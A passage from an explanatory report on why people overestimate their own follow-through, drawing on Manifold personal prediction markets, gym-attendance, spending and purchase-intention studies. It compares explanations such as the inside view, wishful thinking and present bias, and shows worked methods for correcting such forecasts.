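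Other people were more realistic about misfortunes. In 294 of the personal markets, yes meant something unwelcome, such as relapsing, falling ill or missing a deadline. These markets had an average final price of 27.7%, and 27.2% of them resolved yes. At the same price, the difference from the other personal markets was 3.7 points, which is suggestive but could be due to chance given the number of similar tests.

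### Late information from the person

Chen and colleagues measured who corrected the prices by adding up how far each order moved the price towards or away from the eventual answer. In personal markets, trading brought the price 27.8 points closer to the answer on average. The person concerned contributed 10.6 of those points (38%), nearly half of them in the last day. In outside markets made by other creators, the creators contributed only 9% of the movement. Other people contributed 18.7 points in personal markets, which was still more than the person concerned, and 34.0 points in outside markets.

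The person's purchases were on the winning side 4.0 percentage points more often than strangers' purchases in the same market. Most of this advantage came from purchases made in the last day before the market closed. For earlier purchases, it was only 1.6 points, which could be due to chance.

Accurate prices in markets on personal goals need not mean that people are good at predicting their own behaviour. If a woman has a market on whether she will go to the gym three times in a week, by Sunday afternoon she knows whether she has already done so. She can also decide whether to go that evening, and she declares the result herself. One user's critique calls personal markets an "officially endorsed form of insider trading", but accepts that insiders may make prices more accurate.

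### Kindness or ignorance

Other people may have been too optimistic because they wanted the person to succeed. In *Concern for others leads to vicarious optimism*, people learned how likely unpleasant events were to happen to themselves, friends and strangers, and were biased towards optimism in all three cases. Increasing their concern for a stranger strengthened the bias.

If traders on Manifold had the same bias, they should have set prices too low for relapses and illnesses. The 294 markets show no sign of this, but the keyword search used to find them missed about half of such questions. When questions were sorted by hand, unwelcome outcomes appeared to be priced about four points too low, but this estimate depends heavily on nine questions and could easily be wrong. People who had previously traded or commented in the person's markets picked the winning side about as often as strangers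 did. If they had been betting out of loyalty, they might have done worse. But they weren't necessarily the person's friends, and strangers made two thirds of the YES purchases by people other than that person.

The other explanation is that traders had too little information. A stranger can read the gym question but can't see the woman's diary or how tired she is. This fits the late corrections, since prices became more accurate when the person whose goal it was traded on what she knew.

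Ignorance alone, however, should make prices uninformative rather than too high. A trader who knew nothing about the woman could still have guessed 45%, the share of such questions that resolved yes. To explain the optimism, we also have to assume that traders treated a stated goal as evidence that it would be met, and so took the inside view of someone else's plan.

In 2,783 of the markets, traders could look up the person's profile and see the results of at least three earlier personal markets. Chen and colleagues divided these markets into three groups by how often the person's earlier answers had been yes. Average final prices rose from 41.5% in the lowest group to 54.4% in the highest. Prices therefore reflected people's records to some extent, and adding the record to the price did not improve forecasts. But prices were between four and seven percentage points too high in every group.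 Traders seem to have known who was more likely to succeed without allowing for how often people in general fail.

On balance, ignorance combined with too much trust in the stated goal fits these results better than kindness does, but the study can't rule out either explanation. An experiment could test between them by giving all the forecasters the same facts about a person and varying how much they cared about that person's success.

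### Why recalibration helped so little

If prices are reliably too high, it should be possible to correct them. Chen and colleagues used markets opened and settled before 2025 to estimate how prices related to outcomes, with a separate correction for personal markets, and then applied that correction to 1,297 personal markets opened later. They measured accuracy by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the price and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), where lower is better. The correction reduced the score by 1.5%, from 0.141 to 0.139. The margin of error ranges from an improvement of about 4% to a slight worsening.

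If 100 goals are all priced at 50% and 40 of them succeed, the Brier score is 0.25. Lowering every price to 40% removes the bias but reduces the score only to 0.24. If traders could instead identify 50 goals with a 70% chance of success and 50 with a 10% chance, and priced them accordingly, 40 would still be expected to succeed, but the expected score would fall to 0.15. Recalibration can't produce this improvement, because it gives the same new price to every goal that had the same old price.

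A constant error generally adds its square to the Brier score. An error of 4.4 percentage points adds 0.044², or about 0.002, roughly the amount by which the recalibration lowered the score.

The score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on how often the answer is yes, and is greatest when yes and no are equally common.

| | Personal markets | Outside events, other creators |
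|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Discrimination | 0.146 | 0.195 |
| Uncertainty | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| Brier score | 0.105 | 0.049 |

The personal markets' score was worse by 0.056, and weaker discrimination accounts for 0.049 of that. James Grugett, who works on Manifold, has likewise said that personal questions tend to have worse Brier scores than more objective questions, such as those about science.

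Prices were even less informative early on, when a forecast would be most useful. In the later personal markets, the price after one day scored 0.230 (lower is better), only about 7% better than the 0.248 from predicting the average rate for every market. For outside events, the price was about 25% better.

Recalibration is still worthwhile for predicting totals. Someone who used the uncorrected final prices to predict how many of 1,000 such goals will succeed would overestimate the number by about 44.

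### Asking someone else

The Manifold results may not carry over to other settings. Traders risked only play money, which may have made generous or careless bets more common. But real money doesn't guarantee good calibration. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that prices for political events on the real-money markets Kalshi and Polymarket are often too close to 50%.

The people whose goals were being predicted chose the questions and usually reported the results. If some claimed successes they had not achieved, the true overestimate is larger than the measured one. Manifold suggests that users motivate themselves by betting YES on their own goals and letting others bet NO, so a market may change the behaviour it is meant to forecast.

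Personal markets were also thinly traded. The typical one had nine traders besides its creator, and they bought about a quarter as much as traders in a typical outside market. Rasooly and Rozzi made small random bets in 817 Manifold markets and could still detect the effect on prices 60 days later, especially in markets with few traders. A mistaken bet on someone's thesis could therefore distort the price for weeks. But even among markets with at least 15 traders besides the creator, the overestimate was 2.3 points larger for personal questions than for outside ones.

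A post on the forum LessWrong, drawing on laboratory research on predictions by peers, suggests that people who want to predict their own behaviour better "just poll a nearby friend". The studies of the computer tutorial, dull work and the daffodil sale broadly support this advice, since people were less optimistic about others than about themselves.

The Manifold study doesn't overturn this advice, because nobody asked the people who set the goals for their own probabilities. They may have been far more optimistic than the traders, as their early purchases of YES suggest. The study does show that other people don't reliably take the outside view of a stranger's goal, even when they have something to gain from accuracy. The observers in the tutorial study often had more information, such as the student's past completion times, and they were judging a task set by the researchers rather than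 a goal somebody had announced. A friend who hears only that the woman means to go to the gym three times this week is in much the same position as a Manifold trader, but one who also knows that she averages two visits and has already missed Monday's session has a better chance of correcting her.

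## Which explanation fits which case

In almost every case so far, people expected to finish sooner or do more than they did. Most of the proposed explanations predict this, so these cases do little to distinguish between them. Cases in which the error disappears or reverses are more informative. Short tasks and spending stand out: people often overestimate how long short tasks will take, and they underestimate how much they will spend.

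### Tasks that take less time than expected

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's book *Time Predictions* (2018), which draws on their systematic review of the research, reports that people overestimate how long tasks will take as much as they underestimate it, with an average error of 20–30%. In software development, a field notorious for delays, predictions for small tasks were unbiased or too pessimistic, while projects of at least 100 hours overran by a median of about 20%.

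Part of this difference between small and large tasks is an artefact. Suppose ten programmers do the same job and each predicts 100 hours, but luck makes five of them take 80 hours and the others 120. An analyst who sorts the jobs by how long they took will find that all the "large" ones overran and all the "small" ones finished early, although the jobs were identical. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen compared 13 studies. All seven that measured a task's size by its actual time or cost found that people underestimated larger tasks more, while those that used the predicted time or the budget found little or no such effect.

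Experiments that fix the size of the task in advance avoid this problem and still show the difference, at least for small tasks. In the laboratory, Roy and Christenfeld put the dividing line at about two minutes, but that line depends on what else people have been judging. In one experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, people watched a circle on a screen and then held down a key for what seemed the same length of time. When the circle's durations ranged from 494 to 847 milliseconds, people held the key too briefly for the longest one. A week later, when the range was 847 to 1,200 milliseconds, they held it too long for the same 847 milliseconds.

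Software professionals who had just judged a large task predicted a median of 195 hours for a medium-sized one, while those who had just judged a small task predicted 95 hours for the same medium-sized task. People seem to shift their estimates towards whatever amount they consider normal at the time. This can be reasonable, because an estimate close to the average for similar tasks is often the safest one when little else is known.

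The same pull can make people too optimistic when they are asked how much they will do. Students given five minutes to read expected to get through four pages, while students given 30 minutes expected to get through only ten, so the first group expected to read more than twice as fast. A researcher could therefore find pessimism by asking how long a short task will take, or optimism by asking how much someone will do in a short time.

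Projects may also overrun more often because people are more likely to start the ones they underestimate. Suppose that repainting a kitchen takes 20 hours, and that half of the couples who consider it expect 15 hours and half expect 25. If only the first half go ahead, every project will overrun by a third, even though the predictions were right on average across all the couples. This kind of selection may have affected the hardware-store shoppers and the new gym members, who had all decided to go ahead. It can't explain the computer tutorial, which every student had to complete.

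### Spending more than expected

Howard, Hardisty and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Neutralizing the Expense Prediction Bias*, asked 187 members of a Canadian credit union to predict their spending and later report what they had actually spent, using their online bank accounts. For the coming month they predicted $2,277 on average but spent $2,694, so their predictions were 15.5% too low.

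Wishful thinking doesn't seem to explain why people underestimate their spending, even though most would rather spend less. Members with a savings goal or a generally optimistic outlook made errors much like everyone else's. Howard and colleagues argue that people predict a typical week, which is cheaper than an average one. Suppose a woman spends $480, $500, $520 and $900 in successive weeks, with the last figure higher because her car broke down. If she predicts $500 every week, she will be within $20 in three weeks out of four, but her prediction for the month will be 17% too low. Very cheap weeks don't make up for the expensive ones, because spending can't fall below zero.

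Several results support this account. When 55 students thought aloud while predicting a week's spending, 84% mentioned typical expenses, but only half allowed for unexpected ones. In a laboratory experiment, people made lower predictions when the amounts they had seen included a few large ones than when the amounts were spread evenly around the same average.

In the last week of the credit union study, half of the members listed three reasons why their expenses might differ from those of a typical week before they made their predictions. Their predictions were 37% higher than the other members'. They spent an average of $7 less than they predicted, while the other members spent about $80 more. But when people's estimates are too low, anything that raises them will reduce the bias, so this result alone doesn't show that members had been neglecting unusual expenses.

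Late work could have the same cause. A task expected to take two hours can run six hours over, but it can't finish more than two hours early. If durations follow a lognormal curve, a common shape with a long right tail, and 30% of tasks take no longer than the most likely time, the average task takes about 1.5 times the most likely time. Among the thesis students, 30% finished by the date they predicted, and the group took 1.6 times as long as predicted on average. The students could have judged the most likely date quite well and still looked this optimistic.

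But someone who knows she is giving only the most likely date should not be very confident of meeting it. The students with weekly school tasks met their own predicted times only half as often as they expected. A long tail can explain much of an average delay but not this overconfidence.

### Comparing the explanations

Each cell of the table gives an explanation's prediction, followed by how well the cases fit it. A dash means no case tests the prediction.

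| | Does information about the past help? | Does a prompt about barriers help? | Does the error occur for enjoyable plans? | Does it reverse for unwanted outcomes? | Do observers share it? | Does experience remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside view | Only if people apply it: fits | Yes: mixed | Yes: fits | Yes, if plans leave them out: fits | Yes, if they see only the plan: mixed | No: fits |
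| Wishful thinking | Little: fits | Little: mixed | Yes: fits | Yes: mixed | Only if they care about the person: mixed | No: fits |
| Biased memory | Yes, if it is accurate: mixed | No: fits | — | Only if people misremember them: against | Yes: fits for short tasks | No, and the error may grow: mixed |
| Unforeseen present bias | Only if it reveals the bias: fits | No: fits | No: against | Yes, for temptations: — | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
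| Overweighted intentions | Little: fits | Little: mostly fits | Yes: fits | Yes, if people intend to avoid them: mixed | Less than the person does: fits | No: fits |
| Expected spare time | — | Yes, for competing demands: against | Yes: fits | — | No clear prediction | — |

The column on enjoyable plans gives the strongest evidence against present bias as a general explanation, because telephone respondents were almost certainly too optimistic about leisure activities as well as household projects. Present bias is still the best-supported explanation for dull work at fixed pay on fixed dates. Unlike the other explanations, it also explains why gym members would pay for incentives to go more often.

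Biased memory best explains errors about short tasks done in one sitting. *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration* (Roy and Christenfeld, 2007) found that people didn't underestimate how long a task would take when it was new to them, which is what we would expect if misleading memories cause the error. In the experiments by Roy and colleagues, telling people how long an earlier task had really taken also improved their predictions. Biased memory explains other cases less well. Thesis students were far too optimistic even though most had never written a thesis before, and gym members who saw an accurate graph of their past visits made the same forecasts as those who didn't. Memory also can't fully explain why people underestimate their spending, because a control group of 416 Americans expected to spend 9% less in the coming week than they remembered spending in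 the past one.

The results on barriers conflict. Poon and colleagues found that asking about obstacles and competing demands did not change predictions, which is a problem for the inside view and for the idea that people simply forget how busy they will be. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe two studies in which recalling past difficulties or imagining future ones didn't improve time predictions. In a few other studies, people who had to list more risks became more optimistic, perhaps because they struggled to think of more and concluded that little could go wrong. However, the prompt about unusual expenses did improve predictions.

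One possible explanation is that the spending prompt asked for only three reasons, which are easy to find. Another is that an unusual expense has a price. Someone who remembers that her car needs new tyres can add $400 to her total, but if she remembers that guests might visit, she must decide how much that lowers her chance of painting the living room. If so, people may leave things out, as the inside view suggests, but reminding them will help only when they know how to adjust the figure.

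Most of the explanations allow the error to persist despite experience, so its persistence does little to distinguish them, even when people get prompt feedback. The credit union members looked up their actual spending every week, but predicted no more spending in the fourth week than in the first. In an unpublished study by Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, students solved Sudoku puzzles of similar difficulty on seven days and learned their time after each one. One student had taken 19, 27, 18 and 26 minutes, and had given up once, but predicted 18 minutes for the next puzzle. He solved it in 15 and then predicted 13 for the one after. Many of the other students also treated their best time so far as the most likely one.

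Prediction markets give a similar result for observers. Chen and colleagues looked at personal markets whose final prices were between 20% and 80%. Prices were 6.6 points too high for people with no earlier results on the site, and 13.7 points too high for people with thirty or more. There is no sign that a long record corrects forecasts, though this doesn't show that it makes them worse, because the two groups may have set themselves different goals.

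An experiment described by Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen comes close to separating wishful thinking from the inside view. People predicted how long a bowl would take to fill with tap water while they watched. Among those with a reason to want a quick finish, people with a strong desire for control predicted shorter times, although they couldn't affect the tap. The task involved no plan or effort for them to misjudge, so a wish seems able to shorten a prediction without such errors.

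Further evidence comes from American football supporters, who over 17 weeks kept predicting more wins for their own team than it achieved, even when they could earn money by being accurate. They were as optimistic at the end as at the beginning. Both cases show that wishes can bias predictions, but neither involves a person's own plans, so they do not show how much of the error in predictions about exercise or household projects comes from wishes.

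### Explanations that can hold together

Several of the explanations describe different steps in the same process. Suppose a woman predicts on Sunday that she will go to the gym three times that week. She wants to get fit, so she pictures a week in which everything goes well. Her intention is strong, partly because the effort is still days away, and she judges how likely she is to go by how strong it is. Her calendar also looks emptier than it will on Thursday. On Thursday the effort is immediate, and she stays at home. Wishful thinking, the inside view, overweighted intentions, expected spare time and unforeseen present bias could all have contributed.

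Present bias and overweighted intentions are especially similar explanations. Someone who is completely naive about her present bias predicts purely from her intentions, which is an extreme case of overweighting them. But present bias is only one reason intentions fail. The overweighting account applies whatever the reason, including a friend cancelling a dinner, so it can cover leisure as well as chores.

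Other explanations compete. People who base their predictions on overly favourable memories are consulting the past, while people who take the inside view largely ignore it. Both explanations could be true of different people or tasks, but they can't both fully explain the same error. The inside view is the better fit for the tutorial students, and memory for the people folding paper rabbits. Present bias and mistaken expectations about free time also compete to explain the gym members' error, because the more of it one explains, the less is left for the other.

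Howard and colleagues' account is an alternative to wishful thinking as an explanation for errors in predicting spending, but it closely resembles the inside view. Their students estimated a total by adding up groceries, petrol and other usual items, much as the students with school projects predicted a finish date from the steps in their plans. Unlike those steps, the usual items come from past experience. People who draw on the past can therefore still make errors if they remember what usually happens and leave out what happens occasionally.

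### Doing less than planned or predicting what one wants

"People do less than they plan" is a fair summary of the evidence on exercise, household projects and giving to charity. It doesn't fit spending, because people spend more than they expect, or short tasks that people finish sooner than they predicted. It would also mislead anyone forecasting social life, because unplanned outings can replace the ones that people cancel.

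"People predict what they want" fits more of the cases. People generally want to exercise more, finish earlier, behave more kindly and spend less, and their predictions err in that direction each time. The relapses and illnesses on Manifold are a partial exception, because their prices were about right on average, but mostly other people set those prices. None of the studies asked people how likely they themselves were to relapse or break a diet, which would be a better test.

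Wanting something, though, does not seem to be enough to produce the full error. Gym members forecast about three fewer visits than they were aiming for, so they did not simply predict what they wanted. Having a savings goal made no difference to the error in spending predictions. In the personal markets, prices were 6.3 points too high for goals that depended on effort, such as finishing a draft, and 3.3 points too high for outcomes that depended partly on chance or other people, such as getting a job offer. People presumably want job offers at least as much as finished drafts. This last comparison is only suggestive, because the goals were coded unreliably and the difference at the same price could be due to chance.

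A narrower description fits better, namely that people predict what would happen if they carried out their present intentions and nothing unexpected came up. This covers the missed gym sessions, the unpainted living rooms and the car repair that nobody budgeted for, and it doesn't require people to believe whatever pleases them. It doesn't explain the errors on short tasks. A pianist who expects a newly learned piece to last 48% longer than it does isn't hoping for a slow performance or forgetting to allow for an interruption. Such errors probably need a separate explanation, based on how people judge and remember time.

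## Correcting an estimate based on plans or intentions

An analyst can correct a plan-based estimate without knowing why people mispredict, if there are records of how similar estimates turned out. A gym manager who knows that members' forecasts are usually four visits too high can subtract four, whether the cause is present bias or members underestimating how busy they will be. The cause matters more when something changes, such as the price, because the manager has to judge whether the error will stay the same.

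### What the figure measures

A goal, an intention and a self-prediction each need a different correction. Carrera and colleagues surveyed existing gym members, whose goals averaged nearly 15 visits in four weeks and whose forecasts averaged 11.5. Those who received no payment averaged 7.2 visits, about half of the average goal but 63% of the average forecast. An analyst who mistook the forecasts for goals and halved them would expect fewer than six visits.

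The wording of a question doesn't always show whether people answered with a goal or a forecast. Juster (1966), in *Predictions Based on Consumer Surveys*, suspected that some people who "definitely" planned to buy a car within six months meant only that they would buy one in the highly unlikely event that everything worked out. Asking for the goal and the forecast in separate questions, as in the gym survey, makes this confusion less likely.

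Sometimes the aim is to learn what people want rather than to predict what they will do. Suppose a council finds that residents swim twice a month but would like to swim six times. It can use the first figure to decide how many lifeguards to hire. To decide whether residents would welcome longer opening hours, it also needs the second figure, and "correcting" the six to two would remove the information about what residents want.

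### Starting from past behaviour

Records of the same people's recent behaviour, if they exist, are usually the best place to start. The unpaid gym members had averaged 6.9 visits over the previous four weeks. Using that average as the forecast would have been wrong by only 0.3 visits, while the members' own forecasts were wrong by 4.3.

For a single member, it's better to move the past figure some way towards the group's average, because an unusually busy month is partly luck. Carrera and colleagues found that members who had gone one more time than others in the previous four weeks went only 0.685 more times in the next four. A line with that slope through the two averages gives

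expected visits = 2.5 + 0.685 × past visits.

Someone who went 14 times last month should then expect about 12 visits, and someone who didn't go at all should expect two or three. These figures are approximate because the published slope seems to cover paid members as well as unpaid ones.

Past behaviour is a poor guide when conditions change. Members who received $7 a visit went 13.3 times, almost twice the 6.9 visits recorded before. But members had expected the payment to add 6.2 visits, and adding this to the recorded 6.9 gives 13.1, very close to the actual number. The analyst can therefore take the starting level from the records and the change from the members' predictions, even though the members' own estimate of the starting level was badly wrong.

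This works only if people foresee how a change will affect them, and often they don't. Students invited to take an online survey overlooked the effect of a reminder, and the new gym members whom Carrera and colleagues studied overlooked the effect of a reward for making nine visits. A payment for every visit may be easier to think about. The survey of existing members also asked about six different payments, which probably encouraged them to consider how much difference each would make. People may not predict the effect of a new timetable or a friendlier receptionist as accurately as they predict the effect of a payment for each visit.

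### Subtracting or multiplying

Often there are no past records for the people in question, but there are predictions and outcomes for similar people. The analyst can use these matched data to fit a line:

actual = *a* + *b* × predicted.

If *b* is 1, *a* is negative and the line subtracts the same amount from every prediction. If *a* is 0, the line multiplies every prediction by the same number. Any other values do both.

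The choice makes a large difference for the gym members. Suppose an analyst knows only the unpaid group's ratio of 0.63 and excess of 4.3 visits, and wants to correct the forecast of 17.7 visits at $7 a visit.

| Correction | Estimate at $7 a visit | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7 | +4.4 |
| Multiply by 0.63 | 11.1 | −2.2 |
| Subtract 4.3 | 13.4 | +0.1 |

Both corrections are exactly right for the unpaid group, so that group's data alone could not have shown which to use. The line through both groups' averages has *a* = −4.1 and *b* = 0.98, so using it is almost the same as subtracting a constant.

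Subtracting a fixed number of visits from each plan would have worked badly in the trial in which gym members filled in a timetable. They planned an average of 7.04 visits in 13 days and made 2.33, and each additional planned visit was associated with only 0.28 additional actual visits. A line with that slope through the averages has an intercept, *a*, of about 0.36.

| Planned visits | Fitted line | Multiply by 0.33 | Subtract 4.7 |
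|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | −1.7 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 5.3 |

Here multiplication comes close to the line, while subtraction predicts a negative number of visits for people with modest plans and too many visits for people with ambitious ones.

The two cases differ because a higher payment in the survey raised both forecasts and gym attendance, whereas some members in the planning trial planned more sessions than others partly because they were more active and partly, it seems, because they were more hopeful. An analyst should therefore use data that compare members with each other to correct individual members' forecasts, though data that compare prices are better for correcting a forecast for a new price.

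Subtracting the average error can also be impossible when predictions are probabilities. The telephone respondents with household projects and leisure plans overestimated their chances by 36 points on average, but subtracting 36 points from a prediction of 30% would give a negative probability. The published correlation and standard deviations imply a line with an *a* of almost zero and a *b* of 0.46, which lowers a prediction of 30% to 14% and one of 90% to 42%.

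### Fitting and testing the line

A spreadsheet can fit the line, and a small invented example shows the calculation. Six members predicted 4, 8, 8, 12, 12 and 16 visits last month, and made 3, 4, 6, 6, 8 and 9. They predicted 10 on average and made 6. Each member has two differences, their prediction minus 10 and their visits minus 6. Multiplying each member's two differences together and adding up the results gives 44. Squaring the prediction differences and adding up the squares gives 88. The slope *b* is 44/88, or 0.5, and *a* is 6 − 0.5 × 10, or 1. A member who predicts 14 visits should therefore make about 8.

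A line usually fits the data used to create it better than it fits new data, so the analyst should test it on people whose data weren't used. Suppose three other members predicted 6, 10 and 14 visits, and made 5, 5 and 8.

| Method | Estimates | Average miss |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6, 10, 14 | 4.0 |
| Subtract 4 | 2, 6, 10 | 2.0 |
| Predict 6 for everyone | 6, 6, 6 | 1.3 |
| Multiply by 0.6 | 3.6, 6, 8.4 | 0.9 |
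| Fitted line | 4, 6, 8 | 0.7 |

A real test would need far more than nine members and should always include a baseline that predicts the same number for everyone. If the fitted line can't beat that baseline on new cases, members' predictions aren't useful for telling members apart, and the analyst has no reason to collect them. Correcting a real bias may improve accuracy only slightly. Recalibrating Manifold's personal markets improved the accuracy score of later forecasts by only 1.5%.

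If past records are also available, the line can include them as a second input, since each input may add information the other lacks, as in the planning trial.

### Purchase intentions

Market researchers have turned intentions into forecasts for decades. Morwitz (2012), in *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior*, cites a study in which 70 to 90% of market research firms' clients said they regularly used purchase intentions. A typical survey asks how likely people are to buy a product in the coming months, with five answers from "definitely will buy" to "definitely will not buy". To turn these answers into a forecast, researchers need to know what share of the people who give each answer go on to buy.

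They also need to count purchases by people who didn't intend to buy. Juster wrote the total as

*x* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*s*,

where *x* is the share of all households that buy, *p* is the share that intend to, *r* is the share of intenders who buy and *s* is the share of non-intenders who buy. Suppose 10% of households intend to buy a car and 60% of them do, while 10% of the others also buy one. Intenders then contribute 6% and non-intenders 9%, for a total of 15%. An analyst who used the raw intentions would forecast 10%. One who knew that only 60% of intenders buy, but forgot the non-intenders, would forecast 6% and be further from the truth than before.

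Juster found that people who did not intend to buy cars or household appliances made most of the purchases, because there were so many of these people. For exercise, by contrast, Rhodes and de Bruijn found that people who were active without intending to be made up only 2% of the whole group.

An analyst who estimates social outings from people's plans must add unplanned outings to the planned ones that people keep. But a line fitted to all of a gym's recorded visits already includes unplanned visits, so adding them again would count them twice.

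Non-intenders also make forecasts less reliable from year to year. According to Juster, they accounted for most car sales and most of the change in sales over time. If their purchases rise and fall with intentions, the survey will still predict whether sales go up or down. But if a hard winter ruins a lot of old cars, sales may rise without an earlier rise in intentions.

### Asking for a probability

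Juster's solution was to ask everyone for a probability, including people with no plans to buy. *Empirical Evidence*, a later chapter of his 1966 study, describes how the US Census Bureau tried this out. In a pilot survey of 192 households near Detroit, people chose from an eleven-point scale from "absolutely no chance" to "absolutely certain". Only the middle point had a number, "50-50", and suspiciously many people chose it. The next version gave odds for every point, such as "good possibility (6 in 10)", and answers no longer bunched in the middle.

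The bureau gave this version to a random sample of about 800 households that had just answered an ordinary intentions survey, then asked them six months later what they had bought. Juster reports in the study's introduction that the probabilities explained about twice as much of the variation in car buying between households as the intentions did. The probabilities were better mainly because they separated non-intenders with some chance of buying from those with almost none. About 10% of the sample had answered "don't know" about their intentions, and all of them gave a probability.

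However, the households underestimated how many cars they would buy. Their average stated chance was 12%, and 17% of them bought one, even though strikes had made new cars scarce. In the Detroit pilot, the figures were 17% and 22%. Multiplying the 12% by the gym members' 0.63 would give under 8%, less than half the true rate. The credit union members' spending predictions were also too low, perhaps for a similar reason, since people often replace a car because of an unexpected breakdown. For some everyday products there may be little to correct. Brennan and Esslemont, in *The accuracy of the Juster Scale for predicting purchase rates*, accurately estimated how often people bought particular brands.

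Juster also pointed out that a slope below 1 isn't by itself a sign of bias. Unexpected events can only put off someone who is certain to buy, and can only push someone with no chance of buying towards it. People who give very high probabilities will therefore buy less often than they predict, and people who give very low ones will buy more often, but the average prediction can still be right. An analyst who looked only at the most confident people would see optimism in almost any survey.

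Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz (2002), in *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting*, likewise conclude that probability questions are more useful than yes-or-no ones, but that forecasters still need a scale to convert the answers.

### Do intentions improve on past sales?

In *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000) tested whether a company that already knows last year's sales needs to ask about customers' intentions to buy. They used surveys of car buyers in France and the United States and of potential subscribers to wireless telephone services.

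They compared several ways of using the previous period's results to correct the current survey. One applies the previous period's *conversion rates*, the shares of intenders and of non-intenders who bought. Another subtracts the amount by which the previous average intention was too high from the current average. A more complicated method, based on work by the marketing researcher Albert Bemmaor, allows intenders and non-intenders to have different chances of changing their minds. The table shows each method's average error as a share of the error from assuming that sales would stay the same, so lower is better. The last column averages all the methods' forecasts, including those from one method that the table leaves out.

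| | Forecasts tested | Conversion rates | Subtraction | Bemmaor's method | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cars, 1987–89 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| US cars, 1961–65 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| French cars, 1978–87 | 10 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Wireless, six months ahead | 8 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Wireless, a year ahead | 4 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Every method was more accurate than assuming that sales would stay the same, and combining the methods cut the error by about a third. In France, where about 20% of households bought a car each year, combining them reduced the average error from 0.66 to about 0.46 percentage points. Subtraction was much more accurate than conversion rates for American cars in the late 1980s, but much less accurate for French ones. As with the gym forecasts, neither method is best everywhere, so an analyst who can't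 tell which to use can average the two.

All these methods assume that the previous period's error will recur. They are also based on very few forecasts, and in 1997 Lee, Elango and Schnaars reached the opposite conclusion, that past sales predicted sales of cars and houses better than buying plans did. Armstrong and colleagues applied their subtraction method to the 1997 data and the 1997 method to their own data, but each dataset still led to its original conclusion. The difference is therefore probably due to the surveys. The 1997 survey offered only "yes", "no" and "maybe" as answers, and the sales figures came from people other than those surveyed. Subtraction also sometimes predicted negative sales with the 1997 data, which Armstrong and colleagues replaced with zero.

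Armstrong and colleagues say that intentions should be useful for predicting behaviour when the event matters to people, they have a plan and can carry it out, and they are unlikely to learn anything that would change it. The survey must also reach the person who makes the decision, who must answer truthfully. Buying a car within a year meets these conditions fairly well, but going to the gym on a particular Thursday meets them less well because a tiring day at work can change the plan.

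### The effect of asking

A survey can change the behaviour it is meant to predict, so a correction that fits the people who answered it may not fit people who didn't. In Sherman's 1980 experiment, 31% of the people who had first predicted whether they would agree to collect for charity later agreed, compared with 4% of those who had made no prediction.

Suppose a charity surveys 200 people in a town of 10,000, finds that 48% expect to help, as in Sherman's study, and then asks the whole town. Without a correction, it would expect 4,800 volunteers. If it instead used the 31% of surveyed people who actually agreed, it would still expect 3,100. But if the people it hadn't surveyed behaved like Sherman's comparison group, only 4% of them would agree, giving a total of about 450 volunteers (62 surveyed and 392 not). Few surveys are likely to have so large an effect, but a correction based on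 people who were surveyed can still overestimate how many others will agree.

Asking people about their intentions can also make those intentions look more informative than they are. In *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?* (2005), Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz compared customers who had answered a survey about their purchase intentions with similar customers who hadn't. They used data on both groups to estimate the intentions people had before the survey. On average, the correlation between these intentions and later purchases was 58% higher among the customers who answered. Answering seems to make people act more consistently with intentions they already had. Conversion rates from a panel of regular respondents may therefore overstate how often intenders in the wider population buy and understate how often non-intenders do.

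Armstrong and colleagues considered whether their results could be due to the same people having reported both intentions and purchases. For wireless services, they also had subscription figures from other households and from the whole market. When they used these figures, forecasts based on intentions were still more accurate than those based on past sales.

The best safeguard is to leave a randomly chosen group out of the survey and compare the two groups' behaviour. A gym can do this easily because it records everybody's visits. If members who answered the survey go more often than those left out, the manager should fit the correction to the unsurveyed members' average attendance before forecasting for the rest.

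### Borrowing a correction

An analyst without matched data has to take a correction from other people's studies, and so has to choose a reference class. The table shows how widely results vary even among studies of gym visits. The last column gives how many more visits people predicted than they made, converted to four weeks.

| Group | Actual ÷ predicted | Excess visits |
|---|---|---|
| Existing members, no payment | 0.63 | 4.3 |
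| Existing members, $7 a visit | 0.75 | 4.4 |
| New members, first six weeks | 0.52 | 5.7 |
| New members, end of second month | 0.33 | 8 |
| Berkeley students and staff who did not regularly use a gym | 0.18–0.40 | 4–8 |
| Californian health club users' forecasts, New England members' visits | 0.44 | 4.9 |

The figure for new members' first six weeks comes from the 18 visits they expected to make, at three a week, and the control group's average of 9.41. The last row is the least trustworthy because it compares different people.

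The highest ratio is about four times the lowest, while the largest excess is only about twice the smallest. For a group that expects to go to the gym often, subtracting one to two visits a week would therefore be a safer correction than multiplying by any single number. Subtracting that many wouldn't suit people who forecast only one visit a week.

Suppose a leisure centre asks people who join in January how often they will come, and they say 12 times in four weeks. The new members in the table are the closest match. A reasonable forecast would be about 6 visits (6.3 using their six-week ratio), and probably between 4 and 8, because their ratios ranged from two thirds in the first week to one third after two months. If the centre didn't know whether the people it asked were new members, it would have to allow for most of the ratios in the table, and the range would widen to between 2 and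 9. Such a range reflects only the differences between the studies in the table, so the result at a centre unlike any of them could fall outside it.

Borrowing a ratio from another study is even riskier when the plans differ in kind. Multiplying the hardware-store shoppers' average prediction of 92% by the telephone respondents' ratio of 0.46 gives 42%, but 75% of the shoppers finished. Multiplying the telephone respondents' average prediction of 67% by the shoppers' ratio of 0.82 gives 55%, but only 31% of the respondents finished. If the analyst can't find a study with a similar question, it may be better to ignore the predictions and rely only on how often similar people act.

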